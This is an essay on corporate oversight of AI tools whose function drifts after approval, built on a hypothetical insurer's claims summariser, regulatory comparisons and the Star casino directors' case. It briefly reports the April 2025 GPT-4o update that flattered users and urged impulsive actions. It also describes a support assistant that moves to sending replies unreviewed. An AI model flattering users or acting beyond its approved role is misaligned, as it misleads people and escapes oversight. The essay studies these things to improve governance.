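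Horizon suggests comparing the records staff keep for their own use with those they prepare for the board. At the insurer, handlers may have a shared list of mistakes the summariser often makes. If the list has sixty entries and the quarterly report mentions no known errors, someone between the handlers and the board has left them out.

A passing audit is easier to interpret if readers know what a bad result would look like. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit recording a failure from one auditor that awarded tools a "pass" on various standards. Its clients may all have had good tools, or those with bad results may not have published them. An outsider could ask how many audits the firm had completed and how many its clients had kept private.

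None of these signs is conclusive, because a small company may supervise its AI well and still keep terrible records. The company could help an outsider tell poor record-keeping from poor supervision by letting her watch a handler work through a dozen claims.

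## When an approved system is doing a different job

An outsider who watches a handler work through a dozen claims learns what the tool does today. To judge whether the company approved that job, she also needs a standard for deciding when two jobs are the same, which the tool's name and version number don't provide.

Erpenbach would ask whether the system still shapes the same decision, carries the same risk and answers to the same duty. Risk and duty are conclusions, and two honest reviewers could disagree about them. It is easier to begin with five questions that someone can answer by looking:

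1. Which decision does the output affect?
2. For what purpose do people use it?
3. Whose data does it work on?
4. What can it do without anyone's approval?
5. How closely do people follow it?

The first two questions can have different answers. Two teams may use the same summary when deciding whether to pay a claim, one to save reading time and the other to look for reasons to refuse it.

A system's job changes slightly from month to month, so the questions need a threshold for which changes matter. A sensible threshold is whether the people who approved the system would have wanted different controls if they had known about the change. Adding a suggested outcome would meet this threshold, unlike moving the summary to the other side of the screen. Hindsight may affect this judgment, but a committee can reduce its influence by listing, when it approves a system, the changes that would make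 it reconsider.

If the supplier installs a faster model, but handlers still get accurate summaries and still read the files, all five answers stay the same, so under this test the system is doing the same job. If the fraud team starts using the summaries to choose whom to investigate, the job has changed, even if the software hasn't. A company that only tracks versions would review the faster model but miss the fraud team's new use of the summaries.

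### How the job changes

The best-documented route is an update by the provider. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Before the release, automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

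Companies whose staff used ChatGPT were unlikely to notice the change, because OpenAI had expected it to be subtle and did not announce it proactively. ChatGPT probably still did its job for an employee who used it to correct her grammar, but not for a manager who used it to find weaknesses in her plans, because it now tended to agree with her. The episode lasted only a few days, and OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates. It is good evidence that a provider's own tests can miss an important change, but weak evidence that such changes go unnoticed for months.

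Changes can also go unnoticed when a company uses an API, an interface that lets its software send text to a model on someone else's computers. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with the versions Meta had published, and found that eleven gave a detectably different pattern of answers. The answers weren't necessarily worse, but a customer's tests of the published version would not have covered the version she was using.

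Even a seemingly harmless change can matter if other software depends on the output. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, found that the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. The newer version had started putting formatting marks around its code. A programmer could easily delete them, but they would have broken the system of a company that fed the answers straight into another program.

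Users can also give unchanged software a new job. OpenAI wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. This shift made the April update more dangerous than it would have been for a tool used mostly to draft e-mails.

There is less evidence about repurposing inside companies, so the discussion relies on invented cases. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a hypothetical retailer that buys a tool to rank outside applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department then uses it to decide on promotions, feeding it performance reviews and attendance records. An employee who had been ill for two months could lose a promotion because of data that nobody had tested the tool on.

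The attendance records are also an example of new data. Another is what Erpenbach calls a retention feature, which lets a system keep information between sessions. OpenAI found that users' stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that they did so broadly.

New tools matter because they can let a system act. NHIMG's *Role-Boundary Drift*, an entry in a security glossary, describes a support assistant that first summarises customers' problems, later drafts replies and finally sends them. Each step looks like a small convenience, and a team might add all three without asking for a new review. But once the assistant sends its own replies, a customer may act on a mistake before any employee has seen it. The entry gives no estimate of how often this happens.

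A change of vendor should be the easiest change to catch, because somebody has to sign the new contract. But the company may edit the vendor's name in the register and keep the old approval. It is harder to notice when a vendor changes its own supplier. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, many vendors build their products on another company's AI, so a bank may depend on a firm it has no contract with. A vendor can also add AI to a product that had none. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* reports that US state examiners may therefore ask for records of recent platform changes even if an institution says it uses no AI.

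People can come to rely more on a tool without any change in its software. Someone who has seen it give the right answer a hundred times will probably check the next answer less carefully, and up to a point that is reasonable. Some evidence suggests that using AI also changes how people work without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI before and after the centres introduced an AI system for spotting growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall, and it is only indirect evidence that the doctors had come to rely on the system.

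### From March to September at the insurer

Suppose that in January the insurer's committee approves its claims tool to summarise files. In March an update adds a suggested outcome to each summary, but the tool's register entry never changes. Each month the tool then suggests rejecting 1,500 claims, and 75 of those suggestions are wrong. Handlers overrule 180 of the 1,500 suggestions in April (12%) and only 12 in September (0.8%).

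At least 63 customers had valid claims rejected in September, even if all 12 departures that month corrected mistakes. If handlers chose the 12 at random, the number was about 74. April's figure doesn't set a similar minimum, because handlers could have corrected anywhere from none to all 75 of the mistakes.

The claims manager might see an improvement in the same figures. At least 105 of April's 180 departures overruled a correct suggestion, so the insurer was paying claims it didn't owe. If handlers caught as many mistakes as they could have in each month, April had 105 wrong payments and September had 63 wrong rejections, with no other errors in either month. Wrong decisions would then have fallen by 40%, but their cost would have moved from the insurer to its customers. A report to the board that counted only errors, or only the cost of claims, would show the tool doing well.

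| Question | As approved in January | In September | When a check could have found the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decision? | What a handler reads first | Whether to pay the claim | March |
| For what purpose? | To save reading time | To recommend an outcome | March |
| Whose data? | Customers' claim files | The same | Never |
| What can it do alone? | Display text | The same | Never |
| How closely do people follow it? | Handlers read the files and decide | Handlers follow 99.2% of suggested rejections | By August |

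Asking about the decision and its purpose would have revealed the change in March, provided that somebody looked at a summary after the update. The question about reliance takes longer to answer, because no single month's departures look very different from the last. The insurer can compare departures with the number of suggestions the tool gets wrong, which is 75 a month. If handlers depart from fewer suggestions than that, they must be accepting some mistakes. If departures fell by the same number each month, there were about 79 in July and 46 in August. August is therefore the first month in which the insurer could be certain that handlers were missing mistakes, though they may have been missing them since April.

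A diligent committee might have reviewed the tool again after the March update and approved it as a recommender, provided that handlers checked each recommendation. April's 12% would have reassured the committee. By September the tool would again have been doing a job the committee hadn't approved, this time without any change to the software. Erpenbach proposes treating material model updates, provider changes and new workflow integrations as events that may reopen approval. The March update is on her list, but nothing on it happens between April and September. Her separate advice to ask at each review who now relies on the system would help, but only if a review fell in those months.

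### When the rules call for another look

Regulators have had to decide which changes to an approved system should require a new review. The table compares four sets of rules, each covering only some companies and some kinds of AI.

| Rules | Provider's update | New use | New data or tools | Change of vendor | Growing reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | If unplanned and significant | If the new use is high-risk | If unplanned and significant | Unclear if a supplier replaces the underlying model | Not by itself |
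| US FDA change control plans | If outside the plan | If the maker changes the intended use | If outside the plan | A different maker's device needs its own authorisation | No |
| US bank guidance, April 2026 | Suggests monitoring | Suggests further analysis | Suggests monitoring | Suggests validation | Only indirectly |
| US framework for bank examiners, November 2026 | If material | If material | If material | If material | Affects the risk rating, but is not a clear trigger |

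#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main test is a system's "intended purpose", which is the use the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose is on the Act's list. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing as examples. The insurer's tool may fall outside the high-risk rules, because the entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies and does not mention claims.

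Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment, and if it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. According to datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a company that uses a system takes on the provider's duties under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

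CERRE thinks the retailer's changes to its hiring tool would probably count as a substantial modification. It is less sure about smaller changes, such as using the tool for every job the retailer advertises, retraining it on the latest year of applications, lowering the cut-off for the shortlist, or having a supplier replace the underlying model. Much depends on which changes the provider anticipated in its first assessment, so providers can decide strategically how broadly to write it. Anticipating many changes helps customers if the provider also tests them, but merely listing them lets the provider avoid later reviews with little effort.

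Article 25 is also hard to apply when nobody decides to change a system's purpose. In another of CERRE's examples, a company gives all its employees a general AI assistant, and some in the personnel department use it to summarise CVs and compare candidates. It is unclear whether this makes the company a provider of a high-risk system. If it does, many ordinary users of AI could become providers without knowing it. If it doesn't, a company could use AI to screen applicants without any of the checks that a purpose-built tool would need. CERRE sees a similar problem with agents, which may take on high-risk tasks that no one deployed them to do.

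The Act comes close to covering reliance when it exempts a listed system that does not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision. Whether a CV summariser influences the outcome depends partly on whether recruiters read the CVs. But the provider classifies the system by its intended use, before it can see how recruiters behave. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, because it cannot change the system's purpose. That is a good rule against companies that add a token reviewer to escape the Act, but it also suggests that a tool with a low-risk purpose would not become high-risk merely because its reviewers stopped reading the original documents.

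The Act covers reliance once a system is high-risk. The provider has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias, and the company using it has to assign oversight to competent people. These duties are continuing, but a failure to meet them doesn't automatically trigger a new assessment. In *SCHUFA*, the court also considered how strongly a decision draws on a score, but the judgment concerns an individual's data protection rights and doesn't affect the company's approval.

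Nobody knows yet how this will work. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. The Commission's guidelines on classification are also not binding.

#### Plans for change in medical devices

A manufacturer can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. According to the FDA's guidance of December 2024, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The changes should generally keep the device within its intended use,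 so a manufacturer cannot use a plan to turn a tool for reading chest scans into one for reading brain scans.

This is better than discovering after an update that somebody should have reviewed it, and the insurer could write a similar plan into its contract. The plan might allow changes to the length and layout of summaries but require approval for anything that recommends an outcome. The March update would then have breached the contract.

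But a change control plan covers only the manufacturer's changes to its own device. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and a second uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms after surgery. The maker of the first system recalibrates it on newer data, as its plan allows, and its estimates for elderly patients become more accurate. If the update moves some of those patients into the low-risk group, the second system will wait longer before raising an alarm for them. The second system may now be less safe, even though nobody has modified it. A plan also doesn't cover a nurse who gradually stops checking patients when the alarm is silent.

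#### American bank guidance

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced the 2011 document that had been American banks' main guidance on mathematical models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that even a sound model can be risky if a bank misuses it. It says a bank that extends a model beyond its original application should consider further analysis and review its controls. The bank should also check whether a vendor's model remains fit for purpose.

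Two other parts of the guidance are relevant to reliance. Under the guidance, a bank may supervise an unimportant model lightly, but should watch for conditions in which the model could become important, as the summariser did. Banks should also consider a model's "exposure", meaning how significant its output is to business decisions, but the suggested measure is the size of the portfolio the model affects. At the insurer, that size would be the same in April and September, because the tool suggested rejecting 1,500 claims in both months.

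The guidance would not cover the insurer's summariser even if a bank used it, because it excludes AI agents and generative AI, including language models. It also creates no enforceable standards. One of the other regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), partly addressed the exclusion on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its own examiners. OCC (2026) uses the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, following a recent executive order. Under the framework, a system's risk rating may depend more on the consequences of failure, the "transfer of agency" and the degree of human oversight than on how sophisticated the technology is.

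Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says that a bank may document what a system is for, who can use it and what it can do, both before deployment and after a material change. National Law Review adds that the framework warns about high-volume approvals that weaken oversight, and advises banks to keep records of overrides. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that the framework also recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if updates, prompts or third parties can change its behaviour.

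Of the four sets of rules, this one comes closest to covering the summer at the insurer. An examiner who asked for a year of override records would see overrides fall from 180 a month to 12. An examiner who asked for a list of material changes would see only the March update, and only if the supplier had reported it, because the handlers' habits did not change materially on any single day. The framework also imposes no new requirements, so a bank that never counted its overrides would not have broken it.

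### What a company can measure

A company can use data it already has, or could collect cheaply, to check whether a system's job has changed. Each measure detects only some of the ways that can happen.

The simplest check is to keep a fixed set of test cases and rerun them after every update. The insurer might choose 200 old claims whose correct outcomes it knows, save the tool's summaries, and compare them with new ones. Repeating the tests every month as well would help catch changes that the supplier does not announce. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, recommends testing updated models on known data and recording which version produced each output.

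The comparison detects only the changes someone chose to look for. OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy because none measured it. If the insurer's test scores each summary for accuracy, the March version could pass even with a suggested outcome at the bottom of every page, so a person should read at least a few. The set may also contain too few of the customers an update harms. If 3% of claimants write in a second language, a random sample of 200 claims will include about six of theirs. Language models can also give different answers to the same request, so the insurer would need to run each case several times before blaming an update. The comparison would also show no difference between April and September, because the software was the same.

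Departure rates can reveal that change. They are easy to calculate from the claims system, but the insurer would have to pair them with the blind re-check of sampled claims described earlier. If a re-check of 200 of September's 1,500 suggested rejections, chosen at random, found ten mistakes, the true number for the month would probably be between about 36 and 135. Handlers departed from only 12 suggestions that month, so even if just 36 were wrong, at least 24 wrong rejections would have stood. The same result in July would not have shown that any wrong rejections stood, because handlers departed from 79 suggestions that month. The insurer should also compare individual handlers, since a team average can hide a few people who check everything and many who check nothing.

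Review time is a rough check on whether handlers could have read the files. If a careful reading takes ten minutes, 1,500 suggested rejections a month require 250 hours. If handlers had those files open for a total of 50 hours, they averaged two minutes per file and could not have read most of them properly. But a file can be open while nobody is reading it, and reviews may be faster because the summaries have improved. Login data showing that files were never opened is better evidence, though it would become less reliable if handlers received a bonus for opening files.

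None of these measures will reveal that the fraud team has started using the summaries. To find that out, the insurer has to trace where the output goes. Access logs show which staff and programs retrieve it, and the insurer can ask each of them what decision it helps them make. Logs do not show what happens after a handler copies a summary into an e-mail, or what employees do with AI tools that the insurer never approved. If no one's safety or money depends on the tool, the insurer could also switch it off for a morning and see who complains. A complaint from the fraud team would be a sign that its investigations depend on a tool the committee had approved for claims handlers.

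## What a board owes when the job has changed without its knowledge

The insurer could collect all of these figures without showing them to any director. If nobody tells the board about the March update or the fall in overrides, the directors can't respond, and courts seldom punish directors for honest ignorance. An unreported change in the tool's job could therefore harm hundreds of customers without any director being liable.

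The Federal Court of Australia dealt with a similar problem in *ASIC v Bekier* (March 2026). A casino company's executives had not told its board about serious risks.

### The Star casino case

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's corporate regulator, sued eleven former directors and executives of The Star Entertainment Group for breaching their duty of care. Star dealt with junkets, firms that bring wealthy gamblers to casinos. It gave the largest, Suncity, an exclusive gaming room and kept dealing with it after the press made allegations about it. Star also let customers gamble with money from China UnionPay debit cards, which UnionPay prohibited, and misled its bank about this. Customers used these cards to withdraw more than $900 million from the bank's cash machines between 2013 and 2019, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment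 senior executives breached duties* (2026).

Justice Michael Lee held that the chief executive, Matthias Bekier, breached his duty in four of the seven instances ASIC alleged, according to Hanrahan's *ASIC and The Star* (2026). Bekier knew the risks were greater than the board papers suggested. A reasonable person in his position would have noticed what the papers left out and told the board, as Ashurst's *When Management Fails the Board* explains. Paula Martin, the general counsel and company secretary, lost on all three claims against her. She had argued that the chief executive decided what went to the board, and that other officers already knew about the problems. Lee held that she had to tell the board herself. In June he ordered Bekier to pay $700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years, and ordered Martin to pay $400,000 and banned her for seven, according to Clayton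 Utz's *ASIC v Bekier*. Both are appealing.

The claims against the seven non-executive directors all failed. According to Mallesons' *Section 180 in action*, non-executives may rely on what management tells them without checking it until they know, or with ordinary care would know, something that undermines that reliance. They must make enquiries if the facts have "awoken their suspicion that something is amiss", or would have made a prudent director suspicious. Lee found that the information Star's non-executives had did not require them to make enquiries.

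The non-executives also argued that nobody could expect them to read board packs of several hundred pages in full. Lee rejected this because a board can control how much it receives. But according to *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* (Furness, Jones and colleagues, 2026), some of the relevant facts were in appendices, and the chief executive's reports understated others. ASIC could not show that the directors should have discovered the rest for themselves.

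ASIC had reasoned that careful directors would have asked questions and acted on the answers. Lee thought this relied on hindsight, because what directors would have learned by asking cannot show that they should have asked. Anyone suing the insurer's directors would face the same obstacle, and would have to point to something the directors knew at the time that gave them a reason to ask about the handlers. It would not be enough to argue that the answer would have alarmed them.

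ASIC's case against the executives also weakened its case against the non-executives, because directors are less likely to notice a risk that executives have kept from them. If a claimant proves that the insurer's head of claims hid the change in the tool's job, the directors can defend themselves more easily.

Justice Lee (2026) did not think Star's board had done its job well. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)*, he warned against reading the dismissal as approval of the board's work and pointed out that the dismissal depended on the case ASIC had chosen to plead. It therefore doesn't establish that a passive board is safe, but it does make an Australian court less likely to find the insurer's non-executives careless merely because they never asked how handlers used the tool.

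Star's executives knew about the problems, but at the insurer each person may know too little to be alarmed. The supplier knows what it changed, the handlers know they have stopped reading files, and the complaints team knows that more customers are objecting. AICD's *Star Entertainment Group* quotes Lee's observation that governance failures "seldom arise because information is entirely absent", and here the information exists but is divided among these people. The duty that Bekier and Martin breached also applies only to directors and officers. Officers include people who take part in decisions affecting a substantial part of the business, but a claims manager may be too junior to qualify. If she is the only person who knows, perhaps nobody is liable under this duty.

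However, executives can acquire knowledge casually. Star's executives received some important documents by email with only "FYI" in the message. Furness and colleagues note that the court sometimes treated this as enough to show that the recipient knew the contents, or at least should have read them. If someone forwarded the insurer's chief executive the supplier's note about the March update, he would find it hard to claim that he had never heard of the suggested outcomes.

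The rule on reliance also has an exception. Directors cannot substitute management's advice for their own attention to an important matter that belongs specifically to the board, according to Lawyers Weekly's *AI regulation lag no excuse for directors, Chief Justice says*. The annual accounts in *Healey* were such a matter. Approving a claims tool normally isn't, but a claimant could argue that it became one if the board had reserved that approval for itself. That would create an awkward incentive, because directors would be safer leaving the approval to managers than giving it themselves.

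Lee also commented on directors' own use of AI, although he did not need to do so to decide the case. The law firm Maddocks describes his remarks as "general comments and observations". He accepted that many directors already use AI informally to prepare for meetings. He thought it could help them cope with long board packs if boards adopted formal policies on its use, but that it "cannot displace judgment". According to *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026), this was the first Australian case to consider AI in the boardroom.

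The remarks don't cover how a board should oversee AI elsewhere in the company, but a director's own use of AI can weaken that oversight. A director who reads only an AI summary of a 400-page pack could miss a complaints report on page 380, and she would then be supervising the handlers the same way they supervise the tool.

### Warnings that the monitoring has failed

In Delaware, a claimant must prove that directors acted in bad faith, and Pierluigi Matera does not think AI changes this. But AI may change the kind of warning directors receive. In *Algorithmic Oversight*, he uses the term "second-order red flags" for signs that a company's monitoring is failing. His examples include the mismatch with outside complaints described earlier, a model that drifts or performs worse, and an alert rate that stays stable for no clear reason. In his post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he adds that a fall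 in alerts may be as worrying as a rise in detected risk.

Suppose a bank's software used to flag 500 suspicious payments a month and now flags 100. Either there is less crime or the software is missing more of it. Even a director who does not know which is true can see that somebody should find out.

Matera writes about AI that monitors a company, whereas the insurer's tool does part of the company's main work. His argument still applies if we treat the handlers as the monitoring system. Each time a handler overrules the tool, she in effect raises an alert about it, so the fall in overrides at the insurer resembles the fall in alerts at the bank.

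A court might not treat such a fall as a red flag, since the tool may have improved. An ambiguous statistic is much weaker than the clear warning that Zurn required in the Boeing case. None of the Delaware decisions that Matera cites involved an AI system, so second-order red flags are his prediction of how judges will reason. These flags are probably more useful for deciding what directors should look at than for predicting which directors will be liable.

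Officers have owed their own duty of oversight since *McDonald's*, and in Matera's view they must make sure that credible warnings reach the board. Bekier and Martin failed to do much the same thing, though under Australian law.

### What regulators ask of boards

A regulator can criticise a board without proving that any director breached a duty. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, insurers and pension funds, examined how a group of large firms were using AI in late 2025. In a letter to the whole industry on 30 April 2026, APRA (2026) reported that many boards were still developing the technical knowledge needed to challenge management about AI. It also thought boards relied too much on suppliers' presentations and summaries. It did not say how many firms it had examined or how many fell short, so the letter is weak evidence of how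 common these problems are.

APRA expects boards, at a minimum, to know enough about AI to question management effectively. It also expects them to oversee an AI strategy that includes monitoring and reporting, with "clearly defined triggers" for taking action when AI is "not operating as expected". Such triggers could have helped the insurer, but only if its board had thought carefully about what it expected of the handlers as well as the tool, and had said so. A trigger based on the tool's accuracy would not have gone off, because the tool was no less accurate in September than in April.

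The letter might help a claimant get past the obstacle in *Bekier*. One weakness APRA found was poor monitoring of AI after firms had started using it. A director of an Australian insurer who has read this has a reason to ask about her own company, even if nothing seems wrong there. A court might not think that enough. In *Bekier*, the claims against Star's non-executives failed even though the press was reporting on links between junkets and Crown, a rival casino company, during part of the period the case covered. But APRA's letter is more specific than press reports about a competitor, because it sets out what the regulator expects boards to do.

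APRA said in a statement published with the letter that it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage". But it warned in the letter that it would supervise firms more strictly if they managed AI risks badly, and take enforcement action where appropriate.

President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The one-page document is voluntary, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The committee receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders, and must make sure the company fixes any problems they find, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

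The accord is for companies that develop advanced models, so it does not cover the insurer. It also mainly addresses dangers such as hacking and chemical weapons, rather than a customer's staff coming to rely on a tool. But the insurer could copy the way the committee gets its information. Star's non-executives depended on two executives to pass on bad news, while a committee that also hears from an outside auditor has another way to learn it. At the insurer, the internal auditor could report directly to a committee of non-executive directors on how handlers use the tool.

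### How a functional continuity review could work

Under Erpenbach's proposal, a company looks for changes in a system's job without waiting for a warning. Besides the triggers and the question about reliance described earlier, she wants reports to name the decisions a system influences, and a record each time of whether its role is still the approved one. She does not specify who answers the questions or how large a change has to be. Using the five questions from the previous section, a company could fill in the details like this:

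1. **Approval.** The committee describes the tool's job by answering the five questions, and lists the changes that would make it reconsider.
2. **Triggers.** A review starts after an event (such as an update, a new supplier or a new team using the output), on a fixed date, or when a number crosses a limit. For the insurer, that number could be monthly overrides falling below the tool's usual number of mistakes.
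3. **Answers.** The people who use the output say what they do with it. Someone from another department watches them work and compares their answers with the logs. The supplier answers only for what it changed in the software.
4. **Record.** The reviewer writes down the software version, the claims she watched, which files the handlers opened, who else receives the output, and any difference from the approved job.
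5. **Decision.** If the committee would have wanted different controls for the job the tool now does, its approval reopens. It can approve the new job with new controls, restore the old job or switch the tool off. The board then receives a list of the tools whose jobs have changed and what management did about each.

The claims manager should not answer the questions alone. She may not know what her handlers do when they are busy, and a tool that cuts the cost of claims makes her department look good.

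At the insurer, the January approval would state that the tool summarises files and that the committee would reconsider if the tool began to recommend outcomes. The March update would trigger a review. The reviewer would read ten summaries, see the suggested outcomes and send the tool back to the committee. The committee might then approve the new job on condition that handlers read the file before refusing any claim.

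By the next scheduled review, in June, some handlers have begun to skip the files. June's 113 overrides still look healthy, because the tool makes only 75 mistakes a month. The reviewer asks experienced staff to decide again, from the files, 200 of the suggested rejections, and they find ten mistakes. If the handlers had let six of those ten stand, the committee would know that its condition was not working. Without the June review, the fall in overrides would have triggered a review after August.

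If the insurer discovered the problem only at the end of September, its board would also have to deal with the earlier refusals. Since April, handlers would have followed about 8,400 suggestions to refuse a claim, and between 92 and 450 of those claims would have been valid. Rereading all the files at ten minutes each would take about 1,400 hours. Directors who corrected the procedure for October but left the valid claims unpaid would knowingly leave the company in breach of its promises.

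Erpenbach illustrates the review with an invented example, names no company that has tried it, and gives no figures on how many changes it catches, so its effectiveness is untested. A company with 40 AI systems could test it by choosing 20 at random for regular reviews, then asking outside observers to inspect all 40 after a year. If the observers found that the jobs of six reviewed systems had changed, it would be encouraging if the reviews had already caught five of those changes, but if they had caught only one, the company could stop doing them. The 20 systems without reviews would show how many changes the company notices without them.

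### The same board with and without a complaints report

Suppose the insurer held no reviews, and its board meets in October. In one version, the only relevant figure in the board papers shows a fall in the cost of claims. In the other, the papers also include a complaints report. Complaints about refused claims rose from 10 in April to 40 in September, and the insurer reversed 25 of those 40 refusals once somebody read the file. In both versions, the directors note the papers and move on.

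| Standard | Only the fall in claims costs | The complaints report as well |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware's duty of oversight | Liability is very unlikely if the board has a working system for reports on claims | Liability is possible only if the warning was clear and the directors knowingly ignored it |
| Australia's duty of care | Liability is unlikely for non-executives, unless something else gave them a reason to ask | The claim is much stronger, because the report could make a prudent director suspicious |
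| England's duty of care | A claim is arguable, because directors must keep supervising what they delegate | The claim is stronger, but damages require proof that asking would have prevented a loss |
| APRA's expectations | The board falls short, because it has no triggers for acting | The board falls short, and its failure to respond makes matters worse |
| What the insurer owes its customers | Payment of valid claims and an explanation | The same |

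The complaints report makes the largest difference in Australia. The insurer reversed most of the refusals that customers disputed, which suggests that the first decisions were poor. This evidence is not conclusive, because customers with good cases are more likely to complain. But a director's duty to enquire doesn't depend on proof, and the rise in complaints might also make her wonder why claims had become so cheap. A court may expect more of her because insurance is closely regulated, a point Ashurst makes about financial services in general.

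In Delaware, one ambiguous report would probably not be enough to make the directors liable. They would be in more danger if quarterly reports showed the proportion of reversed refusals rising for a year and nobody asked why. After the Boeing decision, they could probably protect themselves by asking management for an explanation and checking whether the numbers improved, even if management's remedy failed.

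As in the Boeing case, directors can be safer with less information. The complaints report is the document most likely to help customers, but it also exposes the board to liability. The law limits how far directors can exploit this. Delaware law requires directors to try to set up a reporting system, and Australian directors must take reasonable steps to put themselves in a position to monitor management. But neither rule requires this report, so a board could satisfy both with figures on cost and speed. Regulators have a better chance of changing this, because they can ask for complaints data whatever the board chooses to read.

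### Objections to the review

Suppose a full review takes 60 hours, including 33 hours re-deciding 200 claims. Reviewing 40 AI systems every quarter would take 9,600 hours a year, which is nearly six people's full-time work. But most of those systems probably do minor jobs. If five affect customers and get the full quarterly review, while the other 35 get a two-hour check once a year, the total falls to 1,270 hours, or less than one full-time job.

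The insurer might still conclude that the reviews aren't worth it. If a typical claim is worth $2,000, the 63 or more valid claims it refused in September cost its customers at least $126,000, and the insurer keeps that money unless somebody notices. A company that considers only its own costs will therefore do too few reviews, which is a good reason for regulators to ask for them.

Too many triggers could make the reviews useless. If each of the 40 systems has one update a month, reviewers will face 480 events a year and may start approving them without looking, much as the handlers did. A company could begin with a fifteen-minute look at fresh output after each update, which would take 120 hours a year, and do a full review only if one of the five answers seems to have changed. A quick look would miss a subtle change such as ChatGPT's sycophancy. APRA similarly considers checks done at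 one point in time or on a sample badly suited to models that change, a criticism that applies to any periodic review, including Erpenbach's. Monthly counts of overrides, which the claims system can produce automatically, would help to cover the time between reviews.

The procedure above keeps directors in a supervisory role, though some will object that it is management's work. They only choose the triggers, read the list of changed tools and ask about it. In *Bekier*, Lee drew a similar line. He expected "a level of scrutiny as befits supervision" from directors who rely on others, in contrast to the detailed involvement of people who run operations. A director might also learn a lot from spending an hour beside a handler, but she would be going too far if she told the handler which claims to pay, because it would then be unclear who was responsible for the decision.

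Suppliers may disclose too little for a review to work. APRA found limited evidence of contracts that specifically covered audit rights, model updates or incident notification. It also warned that firms may be unable to see which model or data a product with built-in AI uses. The insurer can still answer most of the five questions by itself, because they are about its own staff and customers. It needs the supplier mainly to explain why the output has changed. An insurer too small to negotiate for notice of updates could rerun its test cases every month and treat any unexplained difference as an event. If it still can't learn enough to control the tool, it can move the tool from claims to less important work.

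Finally, the review could become just another document. According to AICD's *AI and board reporting*, Lee described modern board packs as having executive summaries on top of summaries of summaries, and suggested that the packs serve partly to protect the people who prepare them from criticism. A quarterly sheet marking each of 40 AI systems "role unchanged" would fit easily into such a pack and, like any other clean file, would prove little.

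The sheet would be harder to fake if reviewers had to list the claims they watched and the files that handlers opened. The board could also test reviewers by letting the internal auditor give them a copy of the register with one entry changed to describe a job the tool has never done. If the next sheet still says "role unchanged" for that tool, the reviewer has not checked.
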